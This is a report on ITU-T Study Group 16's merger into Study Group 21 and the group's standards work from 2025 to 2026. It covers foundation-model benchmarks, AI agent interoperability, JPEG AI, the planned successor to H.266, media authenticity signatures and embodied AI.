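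ITU reports that two more drafts, covering remote driving and civilian drones with machine vision, failed after member states raised concerns. SG16 decided to continue both as Technical Reports, which do not have the status of a Recommendation. This was a milder outcome than that of the face recognition draft.

### Digital health

The focus group on AI for health formally ended in September 2023 with 36 approved documents. Q5 and Q28 then had to decide which of the documents could become SG16 texts.

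In Rennes, SG16 also completed two AI standards on Q28's subject. F.781.1 is a framework for checking the quality of medical images used in machine learning. F.781.2 contains requirements for assessing AI software that counts as a medical device, such as a program that looks for signs of disease in a scan.

The work with WHO on hearing also continued. The two organizations finished guidelines on safe listening at venues and events and held a workshop on video games and e-sports, for which SG16 was drafting a standard.

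### The metaverse

In January 2022, SG16 began discussing the metaverse, a loose name for shared virtual worlds. It set up a correspondence group under Shin Gak Kang of the Korean institute ETRI and Kepeng Li of the Chinese company Tencent to find out what there was to standardize. A separate focus group then prepared documents, which TSAG approved and distributed.

The first of those documents to become a study group publication was a technical paper on accessibility, which SG16 approved in Rennes. The group also started work on guidelines for interpreting in the metaverse. The American company Meta had recently joined SG16's work, along with other organizations. Five of the eight new or upgraded members that ITU lists were Chinese.

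Some SG16 members wanted a new Question on how metaverse platforms could work together, but others thought the scope was too broad and overlapped with existing Questions. SG16 could not agree, so it added the metaverse to its existing Questions and its proposed mandate, and asked TSAG what to do about a new Question. By then TSAG had reached a consensus on merging SG16 with the cable television group, so the decision would affect the merged group, which had not yet been created.

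## 2025–2026: the merger into Study Group 21 and its AI standards

The merger that held up SG16's decision on the metaverse began as a proposal from the Japanese government. In January 2024 it proposed to TSAG that ITU combine SG16 with Study Group 9 (SG9), which wrote standards for cable television and for broadband over cable. *Overview of ITU-T Study Group 9 during the Study Period 2022-2024*, by SG9's chair, Miyaji (2024), attributes the proposal to recent trends in technology that had made cable television and multimedia more relevant to each other. The two groups' work was close enough that in May 2024 SG9 had to explain to SG16 how its draft on sending holographic data differed from SG16's draft on holographic services (ITU, 2024).

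TSAG agreed to the idea, and a joint management team met four times to prepare a common mandate and list of Questions. WTSA-24 approved the merger in October 2024 and left the other study groups unchanged, according to APT (2024), the regional telecommunications body for Asia and the Pacific.

SG9 was much the smaller of the two merged groups. Its online meeting in May 2024 had 56 participants from 15 countries and consented five drafts, not counting minor corrections. The first meeting of Study Group 21 (SG21), in Geneva in January 2025, had 499 participants from 39 countries. Only six of its 43 consented texts came from SG9's old Questions, according to ITU (2025). Miyaji reports, however, that SG9's attendance had grown by half since 2013–2016, from 43 to 65. Noah Luo, who had chaired SG16, became chair of SG21.

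### The new list of Questions

In ITU (2025), Luo told TSAG that the two groups had used "a concatenation approach", which means that they mostly put their lists of Questions end to end. They merged only the Questions on coordination and accessibility:

| Old Question | New Question | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Q1/16 and Q10/9 | Q0/21 | Coordination and planning |
| Q26/16 and Q11/9 | Q1/21 | Accessibility |
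| Q28/16 | Q2/21 | Digital health |
| Q23/16 | Q3/21 | Digital culture |
| Q24/16 | Q4/21 | Human factors |
| Q5/16 | Q5/21 | AI-enabled multimedia applications |
| Q6/16 | Q6/21 | Visual, audio and signal coding |
| Q12/16 | Q7/21 | Intelligent visual systems |
| Q8/16 | Q8/21 | Immersive live experience |
| Q21/16 | Q9/21 | Multimedia framework, applications and services |
| Q27/16 | Q10/21 | Vehicular multimedia |
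| Q11/16 | Q11/21 | Multimedia systems, terminals, gateways and data conferencing |
| Q22/16 | Q12/21 | Distributed ledgers |
| Q13/16 | Q13/21 | Streaming and content delivery |
| Q4/9 | Q14/21 | Digital cable television in developing countries |
| Q5/9 | Q15/21 | Software for content distribution over cable |
| Q6/9 | Q16/21 | Set-top boxes and other cable terminals |
| Q7/9 | Q17/21 | Transmission control for data over cable |
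| Q8/9 | Q18/21 | Internet-type applications for cable networks |
| Q9/9 | Q19/21 | Advanced service platforms for cable |
| Q3/9 | Q20/21 | AI functions for cable networks |
| Q1/9 | Q21/21 | Delivery of television and sound signals |
| Q2/9 | Q22/21 | Conditional access and content protection |

This preserved everyone's work but left SG21 with 23 Questions, so in January 2025 it set up a group under Luo to propose a better structure within two years. In July 2026, according to ITU (2026), SG21 merged Q15 with Q16, Q17 with Q21, and Q18 with Q19, reducing the total to 20. All six Questions came from SG9, and Q18 had no active work left.

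SG21 still has all of SG16's old Questions, but Q11/21 looks like a candidate for removal. It covers the videoconferencing and gateway standards SG16 began with. Its experts didn't meet in July 2026, because nobody had sent them a contribution.

SG21 also widened an existing Question, Q9/21, to include the metaverse instead of creating a new one. In July 2026 it consented H.770.2, a high-level architecture for connecting metaverse platforms.

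### AI in the mandate

WTSA-24 gave SG21 nine lead roles. They cover the same subjects as SG16's seven lead roles, plus cable networks and immersive technologies, including the metaverse. The list again does not include artificial intelligence.

The ITU text of the mandate includes the use of "artificial intelligence (AI) and other advanced technologies to enhance multimedia applications and services", and likewise broadband services. This wording comes largely from SG9's mandate, which already covered cloud computing, AI and other advanced technologies for cable broadband. The new text extends the clause to multimedia. In the clause, AI is a tool for improving multimedia and broadband services, which is narrower than much of Q5/21's work. Testing a general-purpose language model, for example, fits the clause only loosely.

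Asia-Pacific states had also proposed a resolution on the safety and trustworthiness of AI in telecommunications, according to the APT. WTSA-24 adopted the assembly's first resolution on AI standards, after WTSA-20 had declined to adopt one.

### How much of the output is AI?

Q5/21 supplied 16 of the 43 texts (37%) that SG21 consented in January 2025. At the next meeting, in October 2025, at least seven Q5/21 drafts went forward for consent and five others had to wait, according to the meeting documents in ITU (2025). In July 2026, Q5/21 supplied 11 of the 46 consented texts (24%).

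The lower share in 2026 is weak evidence that interest in AI was falling. SG16 had held its last full meeting nine months before January 2025, so drafts had had time to pile up. The count also misses AI standards from other Questions. Three of the four working parties met in March 2026 without Q5/21, and their 12 consented texts included one on generative AI in vehicles (ITU, 2026). Q20/21, the AI Question from SG9, is drafting a common format for databases of AI incidents in cable networks.

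Titles give a rough idea of what kind of standards these are. In January 2025, three of Q5/21's 16 titles referred to a protocol or a way of representing data. One was F.748.53, on representing and compressing AI models, which is close to SG16's traditional work. A model can have billions of weights, and a device can load a compressed copy only if it supports the format. None of the 11 titles in July 2026 was as specific. Ten were about requirements, frameworks or architectures, and the other was about assessment criteria.

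Chinese organizations still do most of the drafting. Of the ten work items Q5/21 opened in July 2026, eight have only Chinese editors, and each of these has at least one editor from CAICT, the rapporteur's institute. Brazilian editors lead the other two, one on trustworthy media in public digital services and one on fighting forest fires.

The Question's experts have also released a free AI-assisted tool that checks draft Recommendations against ITU's editorial rules.

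### Benchmarks for foundation models

At its first meeting, SG21 consented several texts on foundation models, including a framework for foundation model platforms (F.748.43) and evaluation methods for AI agents built on large models (F.748.46). No text from SG16's last full meeting had foundation models in its title.

F.748.44 is the benchmark part of a series of assessment criteria for foundation models. SG21 took up the general part, F.748.77, in October 2025 and consented a part on vision, F.748.85, in July 2026.

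A benchmark for these models needs rules about seemingly minor details that can decide the result, such as how many tries a model gets at each question. A buyer who sees only the score can't tell how many tries were allowed or how they were counted. If a model has a 60% chance of answering any question correctly on each independent try, it scores about 60% with one try per question. With five tries, it scores 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99%, if the tester counts the best answer, but 0.6⁵, or 8%, if all five have to be right.

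Another is how large a difference has to be before it means anything. Say model A gets 82% on a random sample of 1,000 questions, and model B gets 80% on another. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.82 × 0.18/1000 + 0.80 × 0.20/1000) ≈ 0.018

or 1.8 percentage points, so the 2-point lead could easily be luck. Testing both models on the same questions usually narrows the uncertainty, but only if the questions haven't leaked into either model's training data.

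Test questions are poorly suited to standardization because models can outgrow a test within a year or two, and an ITU draft can take longer than that. A standard could usefully set rules on tries, sampling and reporting, which stay useful longer. But F.748.44 has the same weakness as the chip benchmark F.748.11, since developers can use another test if they prefer it.

### Agents that work together

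In July 2026, SG21 consented to F.748.93, which sets out a framework and requirements for interoperability between AI agents. An agent is a program that uses a model to plan and carry out a task, often with access to other software.

A traveller's agent might, for example, have to change a flight through an airline's agent. It would first have to find the airline's agent and learn what it can do. The airline's agent would have to check whom the traveller's agent represents and whether that person has allowed it to spend money. Both would need a common way to describe the request and report whether the change went through. If the connection dropped halfway, the traveller's agent would also have to determine whether repeating the request would buy a second ticket.

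Getting AI agents to communicate with each other resembles connecting calls between two telephone networks. But F.748.93 is a framework, so two agents may meet every requirement and still be unable to communicate. Companies already had more specific protocols. Anthropic published its Model Context Protocol, for connecting models to tools and data, in 2024, and Google published Agent2Agent, for communication between agents, in 2025.

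### Generative AI and the slower route

Two of Q5/21's January 2025 drafts went through TAP, the process in which ITU consults its member states. F.748.56 is a general framework for AI-generated content, and F.748.57 covers requirements and assessment methods for multimedia applications that use generative AI. Both came up for approval in October 2025.

ITU's summary of the January meeting gives no reason for the choice. The most likely reason is that these texts touch on matters governments regulate. General requirements for AI-generated content can affect copyright, labelling and responsibility for fake videos. Generative AI alone doesn't seem to have prompted the choice, because in October SG21 used the faster AAP for F.748.72, which covers using generative AI to change the viewpoint of a scene.

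At the October meeting, Russia and the United States also asked to switch two drafts on other subjects from AAP to TAP, one on access to health data and one on rules for copy protection systems. The copy protection text passed in July 2026, while the health data text was still in progress.

TAP can be slow. F.748.39, on an AI cloud platform for maintaining power grids, had its number by April 2024 but wasn't approved until July 2026.

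### JPEG AI

SG21 also consented the core of JPEG AI, T.840.1, in January 2025 as a common text with ISO and IEC. Learned codecs like this one, which use trained neural networks, work roughly as follows:

1. An *analysis network* turns the picture into a smaller grid, with many numbers at each position.
2. The encoder rounds the numbers, as a video encoder does in quantization.
3. Another network summarizes how much the numbers vary in each part of the picture, and the encoder sends this summary first. Encoder and decoder both use it to calculate how probable each possible value is.
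4. The encoder writes the rounded numbers, spending about −log₂ *p* bits on a value with probability *p*. A value with probability 1/2 costs one bit, and one with probability 1/64 costs six.
5. The decoder reads the summary, calculates the same probabilities and recovers the rounded numbers. A *synthesis network* then turns them back into a picture.

Engineers train the networks together to minimize *D* + λ*R*, the same trade-off between distortion and bits used in video encoding. Rounding makes this training difficult because a tiny change to a weight usually leaves the rounded numbers unchanged, so there is no way to measure whether the change helped. A common solution is to add a little random noise during training instead of rounding.

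The networks can produce a smaller file at the same visible quality because they can learn patterns that a fixed transform misses, but they need much more computation. A typical network layer with 128 channels in and out and a 3 by 3 window needs 9 × 128 × 128 = 147,456 multiplications per grid position. If the grid has a quarter of the picture's width and a quarter of its height, each position covers 16 pixels, so the layer needs 9,216 multiplications per pixel, and a codec has several layers. A plain 8 by 8 cosine transform needs 16 per pixel. For a 12-megapixel photograph, the one layer needs about 110 billion multiplications, while the whole transform needs under 200 million.

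A learned codec must also be unusually exact. The standard has to fix the trained weights that the decoder uses, and the decoder has to calculate exactly the same probabilities as the encoder. Different chips can round the same sum differently. A rounding difference in the synthesis network may shift a colour imperceptibly, but one in the probabilities can garble the rest of the file. Engineers can avoid this by using whole-number arithmetic to calculate the probabilities.

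In October 2025 SG21 took up three more parts of JPEG AI, on profiles, reference software and the file format. Profiles let a phone maker support a limited set of the standard's features.

### The successor to H.266

Video experts already had a name for the next codec when SG21 first met. Its January 2025 workshop with ISO and IEC included a session called "Towards H.267/MPEG-Next" and drew more than 500 people. The plan was to issue a call for evidence by July 2025, to find out whether anyone had technology good enough to justify a new standard, and to evaluate the responses that October.

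By July 2026 the work had reached the call for proposals, in which companies submit designs that could form the basis of the standard. JVET was to issue the call for technology that goes well beyond H.266, and planned to evaluate the submissions in January 2027. H.265 was approved three years after its joint team was formed, so at a similar pace the new codec would be approved around 2030.

How much of the design will be neural is still undecided. 4K video at 60 pictures per second has about 500 million pixels per second, so the single network layer in the example above would need about 4.6 trillion multiplications per second to process it in real time. A learned tool can still be worthwhile if it is small or the decoder uses it only occasionally.

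The coding experts finished another codec, T.261, which came out of SG16's call for proposals on biomedical signals in Rennes. SG21 consented T.261 in July 2026, and the experts immediately started work on its conformance tests and reference software.

### Proving that media are authentic

In January 2025 members accepted the management team's plan for the working parties with one change. They added "authenticity" to the title of Working Party 3, which contains the Questions on AI, coding and intelligent visual systems.

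SG21 also set up an ad hoc group on the authenticity of coded multimedia, led by Thomas Wiegand of Fraunhofer HHI, who had chaired the focus group on AI for health. His deputies came from Huawei and Dolby. The group was to define the scope of a new Question by October 2025.

The usual technique is a digital signature. A camera or publisher calculates a short fingerprint of the file, called a hash, and signs it with a secret key. A viewer's software calculates the hash again and checks the signature with a matching public key. If even one bit of the file has changed, the check fails.

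Companies routinely change a file's bits for legitimate reasons. A streaming service, for example, re-encodes a film at several bit rates, and every copy has a different hash from the original. Somebody therefore has to sign the file again after each change, and viewers have to decide which signers to trust. A valid signature shows only that a particular key holder vouched for the file, not that the scene is true.

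The ad hoc group reported back in October 2025 in ITU's *Draft report of AHG-MMA session during SG21 meeting (Geneva, 6-17 October 2025)* (2025). By July 2026 there was still no separate Question on authenticity. SG21 had instead proposed clearer wording on the subject for Q6/21, the coding Question. Experts from Q6/21 produced a technical paper on the framework, workflows and procedures for authenticating multimedia, which SG21 agreed that July along with a technical report by Q5/21 on using AI against misinformation. The subject had been important enough to change a working party's name, but the result is modest because neither document is a Recommendation.

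### Embodied AI

SG21's newest AI project is a focus group on embodied AI, AI that acts through a robot or another physical machine. SG21 held a workshop on the subject in October 2025 and drew up terms for an ad hoc group. It closed the ad hoc group in July 2026, once the focus group existed.

The focus group's second meeting, on 11 July 2026, had 139 participants from 20 countries. They planned 22 documents on subjects including household robots, factories, logistics and how to validate robots with people in mind. One is about finding and removing stray objects inside high-voltage switchgear. The group scheduled its third meeting for October 2026 in Hangzhou, China, with a district government as host.

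In July 2026, without waiting for the results, Q5/21 completed two texts on *ontologies* for household robots. An ontology is an organized description of things and how they relate, so that a robot can work out, for example, that a cup holds liquid, belongs in a cupboard and may break if it falls.
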